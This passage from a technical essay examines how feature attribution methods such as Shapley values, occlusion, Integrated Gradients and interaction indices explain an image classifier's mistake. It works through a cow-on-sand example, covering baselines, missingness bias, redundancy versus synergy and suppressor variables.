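- model B: (−3.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −2
- model C: (0 − 4) / 2 = −2

Deleting the sand raises the margin to +1 only in model A. An engineer who read these scores as terms in a sum would expect the same rise in every model.

| Model | Shapley value, shape | Shapley value, sand | Occlusion, shape | Occlusion, sand | Sum of occlusion scores | Margin without sand |
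|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −2 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +2 | −0.5 |
| C | +1 | −2 | −1 | −4 | −5 | +3 |

Shapley values split the interaction equally. In model B the interaction is +3, so the shape gets its standalone effect of −0.5 plus 1.5, and the sand gets −3.5 plus 1.5. In model C each feature gets half of the −4 interaction. The equal split follows from the conditions that define the method, not from anything in the models. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* lists these conditions as local accuracy (another name for completeness), missingness, symmetry and consistency. Symmetry requires interchangeable features to receive equal scores, and the paper gives a counterexample showing that the scores are no longer unique without it.

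Integrated Gradients can also return +1 and −2, as it does if model C's margin on half-faded pictures is $3o - 4ob$, where $o$ and $b$ run from 0 to 1 as the object and the background appear. If the margin is instead $3o - 4ob^2$, the four complete pictures keep the same scores, but Integrated Gradients returns about +1.67 and −2.67. The difference comes entirely from the half-faded pictures, which no camera would produce.

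Occlusion distinguishes the three models, and each of its scores correctly predicts the effect of deleting one region. But the scores don't satisfy completeness, since they sum to −1, +2 and −5 although the margin changed by −1 in every model. With two features, the sum minus the margin change is exactly the interaction, because each region's score includes the whole interaction. So one can't read the scores as shares of the error, or add two of them to predict the effect of deleting both regions.

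Occlusion can also miss a feature that has a substitute. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested this on text models with planted code words. When any one of three words was enough to trigger an output, removing one at a time changed little, and only 64% of the words occlusion ranked in the top three were planted. KernelSHAP found all three in each of 28 tests. When the output required two words together, both methods found both words every time. Parts of a photograph are harder to delete cleanly than words, but occlusion would have the same weakness in image models because removing one feature changes little when another can produce the same output.

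*InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends testing whether the sum premise holds by training a generalised additive model, which has that form by design, on the same task. If this model matches the black box's accuracy or can reproduce its predictions, SHAP scores are generally trustworthy for that dataset. On a bird classification task, the gap between the two models was large. Reproducing the predictions is the better test, because equal accuracy shows only that an additive solution to the task exists, and the network may have found a different one.

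### The impossibility theorem

The three models show that a Shapley value leaves some repairs undetermined. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a much broader result of this kind for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the score the method would give its term alone.

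The theorem concerns a simple question about a model's behaviour near a given picture: does the output change when feature $j$ moves a little, within a distance $\delta$ of its current value? Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model is constant in feature $j$ over that range, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. A test receives only the attribution scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null. Its specificity is the probability of accepting the null when the model is flat, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the model varies. A perfect test has 1 for both. A biased coin, which ignores the scores, always has a specificity of exactly 1 minus its sensitivity. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every test built on its scores,

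$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so that a user can't conclude that the test beats the coin.

The model class must contain piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. The baseline must also include values outside the range in question, because the proof changes the model at those values.

A small example shows how the proof works. Let feature $j$ be the brightness of the sand on a scale from 0 to 1, with a value of 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Let the margin be a sum in which brightness has its own term $g$. Completeness and linearity then imply that the score is $g(0.8) - g(0)$. If $g$ is zero everywhere, the score is 0 and the network ignores brightness. The score is also 0 if $g$ is zero up to 0.6, falls to −3 at 0.7, climbs back through 0 at 0.8 and reaches +3 at 0.9, but in this case darkening the sand slightly, to 0.7, would lower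 the margin by 3. Conversely, two models can be identical for brightness between 0.7 and 0.9 and still receive any two scores, because $g(0)$ can take any value.

The score is 0 in both cases, so a test based on it alone rejects the null with the same probability $p$ in both. Its specificity on the flat model is $1 - p$ and its sensitivity on the steep one is $p$. These add up to 1, and taking the worst case over all models cannot increase the total.

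Both models in the example satisfy the sum premise, and the method recovers the brightness term correctly. The failure comes afterwards, when someone infers from the term's value how the term behaves. A score of −2 for the sand in model A predicts what happens when the baseline replaces the sand, but not the margin on paler sand or on gravel. The theorem also doesn't show that completeness and linearity conflict, since SHAP has both. It is therefore misleading to describe the theorem, as Sarpong and Commey do, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

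A theorem about the worst model does not show whether ordinary trained networks are that bad. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores, and compared the results of tests based on those scores with the networks' measured behaviour. One task used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether the network's output was flat or varied in a given feature. The pairs of specificity and sensitivity lay close to the line that random guessing would produce. Some tests were more than 50% accurate, but only because one of the two answers was more common, and guessing did as well.

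The image experiments used single pixels as features, which limits what they show about the cow on the beach. Changing one pixel rarely affects a classifier's output much, so the effect is hard for any method to detect. A whole stretch of sand can have a larger effect that is easier to detect. The construction in the proof also works for the brightness of a region, so there is no guarantee for regions either, but the experiments don't establish that region scores are as poor in practice.

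The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than a rate $L$ when the feature moves, and that a variation of size $\varepsilon$ is worth detecting. They prove that $n$ evaluations of the model allow a test with a specificity of 1 and

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 5% of $L\delta$, 22 evaluations give a sensitivity of 90% and 44 give 99%. But $L$ is hard to know for a deep network, and if the bound on it is a hundred times looser, reaching 90% takes about 2,300 evaluations for one feature in one picture. Testing a single suspected feature still takes modest compute. An engineer who suspects the sand can replace it with darker sand, gravel, snow and grass and record the margin each time.

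### Later results on what an explanation reveals

Günther and colleagues generalise the complaint. Suppose someone knows that a model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its prediction for one input. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the candidate functions to a less complex set, where complexity is how well the set can fit random labels (Rademacher complexity). For linear functions, the gradient at one point is as informative as possible because, together with the prediction, it determines the whole function. If the functions may also have steep wiggles of tiny height, the gradient describes only the wiggle at that point, and the set stays as complex as before.

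Whether a SHAP score is informative depends on what one already knows about the model. The scores are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, but informative when the tree is known to be shallow. Günther and colleagues, working with tabular data, conclude that explanations of single inputs to arbitrary complex models are "doomed to fail for fundamental mathematical reasons". A trained image classifier is not an arbitrary function, however, and an explanation of its output can be informative if its developer can guarantee that the output changes slowly as the image changes, or that the explanation stays valid in a neighbourhood of the image. Günther and colleagues point out that image networks trained for robustness often have more readable gradients, which fits this account.

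*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable across models and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which here means that equally good models can rank the features in opposite orders. If grass and cows nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a network that relies on the grass and another may produce one that relies on the cow. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them, so it can't be stable. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which features matter for a task, but less of one for an engineer with one fixed network and one wrong label, because the ranking should differ if the networks do.

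Different attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because methods can agree as a result of shared assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods which satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Two complete methods that both give the sand −2 may do so because they share a rule for dividing interactions, as the three models illustrated.

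### What fills the place of the sand

Every score so far depended on a baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's score, even in an additive model. Suppose the cow's shape adds +1 to the margin, and the background adds 0 if it is blank grey, +1.5 if it is a meadow, −2 if it is a beach and −3 if it is desert dunes. For the cow on the beach, the background's score is −2 relative to blank grey, −3.5 relative to a meadow and +1 relative to dunes. The beach therefore counts as helpful when dunes are the baseline. All three scores are correct, but each compares the beach with a different background. The engineer probably wants to know why the model failed on this cow when it succeeds on cows in fields, and only the meadow baseline makes that comparison.

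Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways of defining the score when a feature is absent. The first replaces the feature with a fixed reference value. The second averages the score over replacements drawn from a reference distribution, regardless of the visible features. The third averages only over replacements that are plausible given the visible features, so that a visible cow mostly comes with grass. The second and third agree only when the features are independent. The third is attractive because it avoids strange pictures, but it can give credit to a feature the network never used.

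Suppose a network ignores animals completely, and its margin for "cow" is +2 on grass and −2 on sand. Half the training pictures show cows and half show camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A cow on sand gets a margin of −2.

- If replacements ignore the visible features, the average margin for a visible cow shape alone is 0. The shape gets a Shapley value of 0 and the sand gets −2.
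- If replacements must be plausible, a visible cow shape is followed by grass 90% of the time, for an average margin of +1.6. The shape gets +0.8 and the sand −2.8.

Both divisions are complete. The network does not use shape at all, but the second division gives the cow's shape a positive score because cows usually stand on grass. This makes the error look half right, as if the network had recognised the shape but other features had outweighed it. Even with simpler baselines, a nonzero score does not necessarily mean that a feature is evidence for a class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP and Integrated Gradients also give importance to suppressor variables, which a model uses only to cancel noise.

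### Pictures that no camera would take

Fixed replacements have a different fault. A photograph with black squares is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to the squares gets mixed up with its response to what they hide. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan. After they blacked out patches that had nothing to do with the tumour, the network predicted "healthy", though the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" was systematic, and it persisted when they avoided the central patches most likely to contain a tumour.

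An occlusion map of such a scan would show healthy tissue as strong evidence for a tumour, because covering it lowers the tumour score. For the cow, every region would look helpful if the black squares happen to favour "camel", or misleading if they happen to favour "cow". Shapley values have the same problem, because most of the pictures they average over have many regions covered at once. Sridhar and colleagues observe that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing.

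Missingness bias can be measured by comparing how often a network predicts each class on complete pictures and on randomly masked ones. One remedy adds a small linear layer on top of the frozen network's logits, trained so that the prediction for a masked picture matches the network's own prediction for the complete one. On brain scans, this improved the importance rankings of both SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's responses to masked inputs. The remedy is a problem for studying errors, because when the network labels a cow on sand a camel, the training target for every masked copy is also "camel", even when the sand is masked. A single linear layer shared by all pictures can't memorise such cases, but the target still discourages the change in prediction that the engineer is looking for. The resulting scores also describe the corrected network instead of the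 original.

Vision transformers allow cleaner removal because they process a picture as separate patches and can run with some left out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to plausible but wrong categories, while transformers that discarded the masked patches classified them correctly. The paper presents this as a way to avoid missingness bias altogether, which is probably too strong a claim when a cow is removed from its background. The remaining patches keep their positions, so the gap has the rough outline of a cow. The transformer that failed on the brain scans had received black patches, so the architecture gives no protection unless the patches are actually left out.

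*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) examines how much of a measured response comes from the removal procedure. It takes two pictures that differ in one factor, such as the background, reveals both step by step from the same uninformative state, and records the difference between their outputs at each step. If the complete pictures produce clearly different outputs, an earlier difference in the same direction counts as "evidence" and one in the opposite direction as "contradiction". If the complete pictures produce nearly equal outputs, every earlier difference counts as "fragility".

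This sorting was applied to 72 models on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs that keep the object and change the background. Revealing the same pictures along a different path raised the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence part barely changed, while fragility grew more than fourfold. A method that reports only the size of responses would have attributed much of this increase to the background. The sorting helps to separate the procedure's effects from the model's, but "evidence" means agreement with the model's own final response. If a model labels a cow "camel", sand that pushes it towards that label counts as evidence.

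### Similar pictures that need opposite repairs

One might require only that an attribution score point towards a change that corrects the label, whether or not it recovers a term. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) study this weaker requirement in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever some permitted change would produce a satisfactory output, the vector of scores points towards such a change. They call it robust if small changes in the input never cause jumps in the scores. They prove that, for any reasonable way of measuring what the user wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

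Their main example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person contrasts enough with the background. Let $d$ be the person's brightness minus the background's. Suppose the site accepts the picture if $d^2 \geq 1$ and the user can change $d$ by at most 1. At $d = 0.1$, the user can succeed only by increasing $d$, since it can go up to 1.1 but down only to −0.9. At $d = -0.1$, the user can succeed only by decreasing it. A useful score must therefore be positive when $d$ is just above zero and negative when it is just below. If the score is continuous, it must equal zero at $d = 0$, so it indicates no direction there, although the user could succeed by going either way.

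The same thing can happen to a classifier's error. Two photographs of a cow that look identical to a person may need opposite changes in brightness to reach the right label, and their attribution maps will then have opposite signs. This jump makes the maps useful, though an engineer may mistake it for noise in the method. Smoothing the maps would remove the jump and, near it, the correct indication of which way to change the brightness. Fokkema and colleagues construct cases in which SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) all fail to point towards a successful change.

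The conflict does not arise for linear models, because the same direction raises the output everywhere. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest that a method could return a set of attributions instead of a single one. At $d = 0$, the set would include both repairs, lightening and darkening the person, whereas a single signed number per feature can represent only one.

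## Errors that arise from features in combination

In model C, neither the cow's shape nor the sand lowers the margin on its own, so no list of single features can account for the error. Adding terms for combinations of features to the sum can still describe the error exactly.

### A term for every combination

Let $v(S)$ again be the score when only the features in $S$ are visible. Each set of features gets a joint term $a(S)$, which is the part of its score that the smaller sets inside it don't account for:

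$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. For a single feature, the term is its standalone effect, and for two features it is the interaction from the four-picture check. For three features, it is the score with all three visible, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the three single features, minus the score of the empty picture.

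The score of any set is then the sum of the terms for all the sets inside it. As Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain, this works for any function of subsets, so it requires no assumption about the network. For the three models, whose empty picture has a margin of 0, the terms are:

| Model | Shape | Sand | Shape and sand jointly | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
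| B | −0.5 | −3.5 | +3 | −1 |
| C | +3 | 0 | −4 | −1 |

The Shapley values couldn't tell these models apart because they divide every joint term equally among its members. In terms of $a$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{a(S)}{|S|}$$

Dividing the −4 in model C equally between the shape and the sand is a convention. Assigning all of it to either feature would also give scores that add up to −1. Measuring the network can't settle which division is right, because removing either feature removes the whole −4. Someone might prefer to assign the −4 to the sand because sand is not part of a cow, but that reason comes from the meaning of the label. The network's behaviour shows only that the shape and the sand in combination contribute −4.

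### What happens to the larger terms

Splitting a model's output among ten image regions gives 1,023 terms besides the constant, one for each non-empty set of regions. Most methods therefore score only single features and pairs, and need a rule for handling the larger terms. Tsai and colleagues point out that the usual requirements (completeness, linearity, symmetry and a score of zero for features without effect) determine unique scores when only single features are scored, but not when pairs are scored too. The main indices differ in which requirements they add or drop.

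Suppose a margin is 0 unless the cow's shape, the sand and a palm tree are all visible, in which case it is −6. The only nonzero joint term is then −6 for the triple. If the list stops at pairs, the formulas give:

| Index | Each region | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −2 | −3 | −15 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Faith-Shap | +1 | −3 | −6 |

The Shapley interaction index treats a pair of features as one unit, adds it to the picture in a random order with the other features, and averages the interaction between the two features at that point. Here the third region is already present half the time, so each pair gets −3. The single-region scores are ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the actual change of −6, so adding the pair scores takes the total far beyond it.

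Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) restore completeness in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. Their index gives each set below the maximum size only its own joint term. It divides the terms for larger sets among the sets of maximum size, so the −6 is split among the three pairs. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares the scores of the maximum-size sets to the remainder of a Taylor series, which contains everything the lower terms leave out. Because of this split, a pair score of −2 could be a real interaction between two regions or a third of an interaction among three regions.

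Faith-Shap uses weighted regression to choose scores for regions and pairs whose sums come as close as possible to $v(S)$ over all subsets, with an exact match for the empty and the full picture. In the example, these scores predict a margin of +1 for one region and −1 for two, although the true margin is 0 in both cases. Sand gets +1 because that is part of the best fit available without a term for the triple, not because sand helps. If triples are scored too, both Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor give −6 to the triple and 0 to everything else.

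The indices can even disagree about the sign of an interaction. In one of Tsai and colleagues' examples, eleven people can produce nothing alone, but when they work together each contributes 1 unit and each pair loses 0.1 units to friction. When the indices score only individuals and pairs, the score for a pair is −0.091 under Faith-Shap, 0 under the Shapley interaction index and +0.1 under Shapley-Taylor. Tsai and colleagues consider a value near −0.1 the natural one. Someone who reads a positive score as cooperation and a negative one as interference would draw opposite conclusions from Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor.

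Pair scores can still be useful. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a language model that classified film reviews. In one review, by someone who had never forgotten the film, "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair had a strongly positive one.

### Integrated Gradients applied twice

The indices above compare pictures in which each feature is either present or absent. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, extend Integrated Gradients instead. A feature's attribution score is itself a function of the picture, so one can apply the method to that score and divide it among the features again. If $A_i$ stands for computing the score of feature $i$, the second-order score is

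$$a_{ij} = A_i A_j f$$

The second-order scores form a table in which each feature's row adds up to its ordinary score, and the whole table adds up to the total change in the output. If the model is additive, all the entries for two different features are zero. Applying the method a third time gives scores for triples.

For model C with the margin $3o - 4ob$, the table is:

| | Shape | Sand |
|---|---|---|
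| Shape | +2 | −1 |
| Sand | −1 | −1 |

The rows add up to +1 and −2, as they should. But the two mixed entries contain only −2 of the −4 interaction, and the rest is on the diagonal. The sand's diagonal entry is −1 even though sand alone has no effect. So a nonzero mixed entry indicates an interaction, but a diagonal entry isn't necessarily the effect a feature has by itself.

Butler and colleagues tested the method on a known function of eight inputs that contained one product of two inputs and two products of three. They trained a model on 500 noisy samples, and the second- and third-order scores recovered the function's structure. In data on Taipei house prices, features such as distance to the metro and the number of nearby shops appeared to act jointly. Neither test involved images, for which the full table would be enormous because a 224-by-224-pixel image has about 1.26 billion pairs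 of pixels.

### Searching for sets of pixels

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full table by searching for a few groups of interacting pixels. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, first divides the picture into regions. Within a region, the search starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score. The method computes the second derivatives of the class score with respect to this pixel and each other pixel, which form one row of the Hessian matrix. A large entry means that changing one pixel alters the network's sensitivity to the other. A ReLU has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation for this step.

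Pixels whose entries exceed a threshold join the set. If the set isn't full, the most strongly interacting pixel becomes the next starting point. The search stops at 2,000 pixels for ImageNet pictures and produces five sets per picture. To score a set, the method measures how fast the output changes when all the set's pixels move together from the baseline towards the picture. It averages the absolute values of this rate along the path and adds up the results for randomly chosen subsets.

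Mehrotra and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Their main measure, ROAD, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and records how much the network's accuracy falls. H-Sets had the highest score in all eight combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet its scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.38, compared with 0.06 to 0.30 for Integrated Gradients and 0.19 to 0.35 for MoXI, a patch-based interaction method. The maps from H-Sets were also among the most concentrated, though MoXI's were slightly more concentrated in two cases.

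Some of this success comes from the choice of starting pixels. With random starting pixels, the ROAD score for ResNet on ImageNet fell from 0.26 to 0.17, below the 0.23 for Integrated Gradients alone. Scores for the other three networks fell less, by between 0.04 and 0.08.

However, H-Sets is poorly suited to the cow-on-the-beach example. Its set scores can't be negative, so they don't distinguish a combination that supports the correct class from one that works against it. The search keeps only positive second derivatives, so it can miss pairs that together lower the class score. It is also more likely to merge pixels from the same segment, and the cow and the sand would normally be in different segments. The set scores don't isolate joint effects either, because they are based on directional derivatives, which would be nonzero even in a purely additive network. Finally, the main tests used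 only correctly classified pictures.

### Two cues where one is enough

Removing one feature at a time can also miss errors that arise from combinations. Suppose the cow's shape adds 1 to the margin, and sand and a palm tree are both signs of a desert. The network subtracts 2 whether it detects one or both of these signs. This is redundancy, in which one feature adds little once another is present. In synergy, by contrast, the network subtracts 2 only if it detects both.

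| | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with shape alone | +1 | +1 |
| Margin with shape and sand | −1 | +1 |
| Margin with shape and palm tree | −1 | +1 |
| Margin with everything | −1 | −1 |
| Own terms of sand and palm tree | −2 each | 0 each |
| Joint term of sand and palm tree | +2 | −2 |
| Shapley values of sand and palm tree | −1 each | −1 each |
| Occlusion scores of sand and palm tree | 0 each | −2 each |

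When two cues are redundant, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there. Occlusion therefore gives both a score of 0, although together they cause the whole error. Measuring the margin instead of the label doesn't help, because the margin doesn't change either. When the cues are synergistic, removing either one corrects the label.

The Shapley values are −1 for both cues in both cases, so the engineer cannot use them to determine whether one deletion is enough. The joint term does distinguish the cases, but its sign is easy to misread. In the redundant case, the sand and the palm tree have terms of −2 each but together lower the score by only 2, so the joint term of +2 corrects for double counting and is not evidence for "cow". For two helpful features that can replace each other, the correction would be negative. The common reading of a positive interaction as synergy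 and a negative one as redundancy is therefore correct only for features that raise the score.

### Three inputs and their parity

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) argues that a single signed number per pair of features can't distinguish unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Its example has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model computes this perfectly, and random values replace any hidden inputs.

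With one or two inputs visible, the average output is always 1/2, because the hidden inputs are as likely to make the count odd as even. It moves to 0 or 1 only when all three are visible. The terms for single inputs and pairs are therefore zero, and the triple has a term of +1/2 or −1/2. Aghilar and colleagues prove that indices that assign each joint term only to groups of its own size, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, return 0 for every pair. The Shapley interaction index and others that share the terms of larger groups among smaller ones return +1/4 or −1/4. A user who looks only at pairs therefore sees either no interaction or a pairwise effect that doesn't exist.

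The zeros appear only if the list includes triples. By the formulas above, if it stops at pairs, Faith-Shap also returns ±1/4 and Shapley-Taylor returns ±1/6. If it includes triples, the index reports the ±1/2 in the correct entry, and only a reader who ignores that entry misses the information. Aghilar and colleagues say the theorem describes an exact failure in a minimal case and is not an impossibility result for all data. Their argument covers functions whose joint terms all involve at least three features. It is hard to say how often trained image classifiers come close to that.

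Their alternative, Stochastic Hi-Fi, gives each feature three numbers. Let $g_i(C)$ be the amount by which revealing feature $i$ reduces the loss when the features in $C$ are already visible. Then

$$\text{uniqueness} = \min_C g_i(C)$$
$$\text{redundancy} = g_i(\emptyset) - \min_C g_i(C)$$
$$\text{synergy} = \max_C g_i(C) - g_i(\emptyset)$$

A feature's uniqueness is its smallest gain in any context. Redundancy measures how far the gain can fall below what the feature achieves alone, and synergy measures how far it can rise above that. In the parity example, the squared loss stays at 1/2 until all three inputs are visible and then drops to 0. Each input therefore has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2.

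These definitions suit helpful features, but for misleading features they label redundancy as synergy and synergy as redundancy. The example with the sand and the palm tree shows this when the loss is the negative of the margin. In the redundant case, revealing the sand has a gain of −2 when the palm tree is hidden and 0 when it is visible, so the formulas give a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 2. In the synergistic case, they give a redundancy of 2 and a synergy of 0. This happens because a substitute makes a helpful feature less useful but a misleading one less harmful, and less harm counts as a higher gain. An engineer studying an error would have to swap the two labels.

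Aghilar and colleagues tested the method on 880 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, in which boxes mark the signs of disease. They divided each X-ray into 14 × 14 patches. The pointing game measures how often a map's highest point falls inside the box, and an overlap score compares the highlighted area with the box. Deletion AUC is the area under the curve of the model's output as parts of the image are removed, starting with the highest-scoring, so lower is better.

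| Method | Deletion AUC | Pointing game | Overlap with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.134 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.335 | 0.114 |
| Random map | 0.309 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| Plain gradient | 0.315 | 0.433 | 0.145 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.332 | 0.268 | 0.142 |

Stochastic Hi-Fi had a lower deletion AUC than Grad-CAM (0.269 compared with 0.332), which is better. The difference in the pointing game was not statistically significant, and Stochastic Hi-Fi's overlap was slightly but significantly worse. But a random map also had a lower deletion AUC than Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM is a weak baseline on this measure. Matching Grad-CAM in the pointing game is not much of an achievement either, since the plain gradient scored 0.433. Stochastic Hi-Fi also computes its scores by masking patches, which probably gives it an advantage in the deletion test, where patches are removed.

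A synthetic dataset with planted feature roles can test whether the method separates redundancy from synergy, which the X-rays can't do because nobody knows the true roles of their features. On the synthetic data, the method's estimates correlated strongly with the truth for uniqueness (0.978) and for synergy between pairs (0.912), but only weakly for redundancy (0.185 for single features and 0.261 for pairs). The method was therefore worst at detecting features that can substitute for each other, which occlusion also misses.

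### Whether the list is short

One reply is that a trained network may have only a few important interactions between features. An engineer could then list them alongside the individual effects and keep an explanation that is almost a sum.

H-Sets provides some evidence that vision networks have few interactions between features. Increasing the number of pixel sets from one to nine raised the ROAD score for VGG on ImageNet only from 0.33 to 0.35 and left ResNet's at 0.25. Limiting each set to 250 pixels instead of 2,000 raised MobileNet's score from 0.37 to 0.42. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that a fairly small subset of strongly interacting features is enough to explain a prediction. But ROAD measures whether the chosen pixels matter, not how many interactions the network has. A set of 250 pixels contains 31,125 pairs, and the method doesn't identify which of them interact.

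Dhamdhere and colleagues predict, but do not measure, "an abundance of strong feature interactions" in deep networks, because such networks excel at building patterns out of pixels. Aghilar and colleagues measured interactions between 26 attention heads in GPT-2, a small language model, on a task that requires choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Of the 325 pairs of heads, 204 leaned towards synergy and 121 towards redundancy, and none was exactly neutral. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each pair's score records its largest interaction in any context, which makes exact zeros unlikely. Heads in a language model are also quite different from regions in a photograph.

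Redundant cues make the list of joint terms long even when the network follows a simple rule. If any one of $n$ cues is enough to subtract 2, then every combination of cues has a joint term of +2 or −2, for a total of $2^n - 1$ terms. Ten interchangeable signs of a desert would produce 1,023 terms of equal size. A network with many interchangeable cues therefore can't be expected to have a short list of joint terms, and photographs often contain several signs of the same setting.

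The number of interactions matters as well as how many features each one involves. Even if no interaction involved more than three features, an image divided into 49 regions could have 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples. That is too many for a person to read as an explanation, though a computer could handle them.

To explain a single error without assuming that most interaction terms are zero, an engineer can divide the photograph into fewer regions. If the only regions are the cow, the sand, the sea and a palm tree, 16 versions of the photograph, one for each combination of these regions present or absent, are enough to calculate all 15 terms exactly. Interactions between parts of the cow are included in the cow's own term, which is fine if the engineer only needs to know whether the surroundings caused the mistake. But a cue that nobody separated, such as the cow's shadow on the sand, is included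 in the term of whichever region contains it.

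## Features that influence a prediction without being evidence for it

Even with an exact list of terms, including joint ones, an engineer has to decide which terms were mistakes. According to the labelling premise, each term is correct or misleading on its own. A term's sign shows which way a feature moved the margin on one picture, but someone who calls the sand misleading usually also means that sand doesn't indicate which animal is standing on it.

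Three properties are easy to confuse. A network *uses* a feature if changing the feature changes the output. This depends only on the network. A feature is *associated* with the label if its distribution differs between labels, so knowing the feature helps in guessing the label. This depends on the collection of pictures, not on any network. A feature *pushes* an output towards or away from the truth if it raises or lowers the margin relative to a baseline. This depends on the network, the picture, the baseline and the true label.

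The network uses the sand under the cow, which is associated with camels in the training pictures and pushes this output away from the correct answer. These three properties don't always occur together. A network can ignore a feature that is associated with the label or depend on one that isn't, and the second case is a problem for the labelling premise.

### A background that corrects for the light

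Suppose a network has to tell pale cows from dark ones. Let $z$ be +1 for a pale cow and −1 for a dark one, both equally common, and let $d$ be the strength of the light, which is independent of the coat. Measured relative to the average, the brightness of the cow and of the background are

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A dark cow in strong sun can be brighter than a pale cow in the shade, so the cow's brightness alone is unreliable. But the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is exactly $z$, so a network that outputs "pale" when the difference is positive never makes a mistake. The background here is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the label but that the model uses to cancel noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates suppressor variables with the same equations.

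For a dark cow in bright sun, $z = -1$ and $d = 3$. The cow's brightness is 2 and the background's is 3, so the output is −1, which is correct. Relative to average brightness, the cow's term is +2 and the background's is −3. Occlusion, Shapley values with fixed replacements and Integrated Gradients all return these two numbers. By their signs, the cow favored the wrong answer and the background favored the right one. But the background alone doesn't indicate whether the coat is dark, and replacing it with average brightness changes the output to +2, which is wrong.

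| Cow | Light | Cow's term | Background's term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | +3 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Pale | +3 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Dark | −3 | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Pale | −3 | −2 | +3 | +1 |

In bright light the background's term is −3 whatever the cow looks like, so it counts as correct for dark cows and misleading for pale ones. Its sign matches the correct label half the time, which is no better than chance. The term is still necessary, because the cow's brightness alone gives the wrong label for about 37% of pictures if the light varies normally with a standard deviation of 3.

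The rest of the argument for repair by subtraction still holds at this point. The output is a sum, the methods recover its terms, and the four-picture check gives −1 − 2 + 3 + 0 = 0.

The network can still fail on pictures that break the rule it relies on. For example, a pale cow might stand under a tree in front of a sunlit field, with average light on the cow ($x_1 = 1$) and strong light on the field ($x_2 = 3$). The output is −2, or "dark", and the background's term of −3 accounts for the error. Replacing the background corrects the output for this picture. But the network uses the field's brightness to measure the light on the cow, not as evidence of a dark coat, and the measurement is wrong here because the field is lit more strongly than the cow. Without that measurement, the network would fail on many pictures it now gets right.

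### Which methods give the background a score

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues in Berlin have built a research programme around this problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* defines their criterion, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features associated with the label. In the cow example, such a method must give the background a score of 0.

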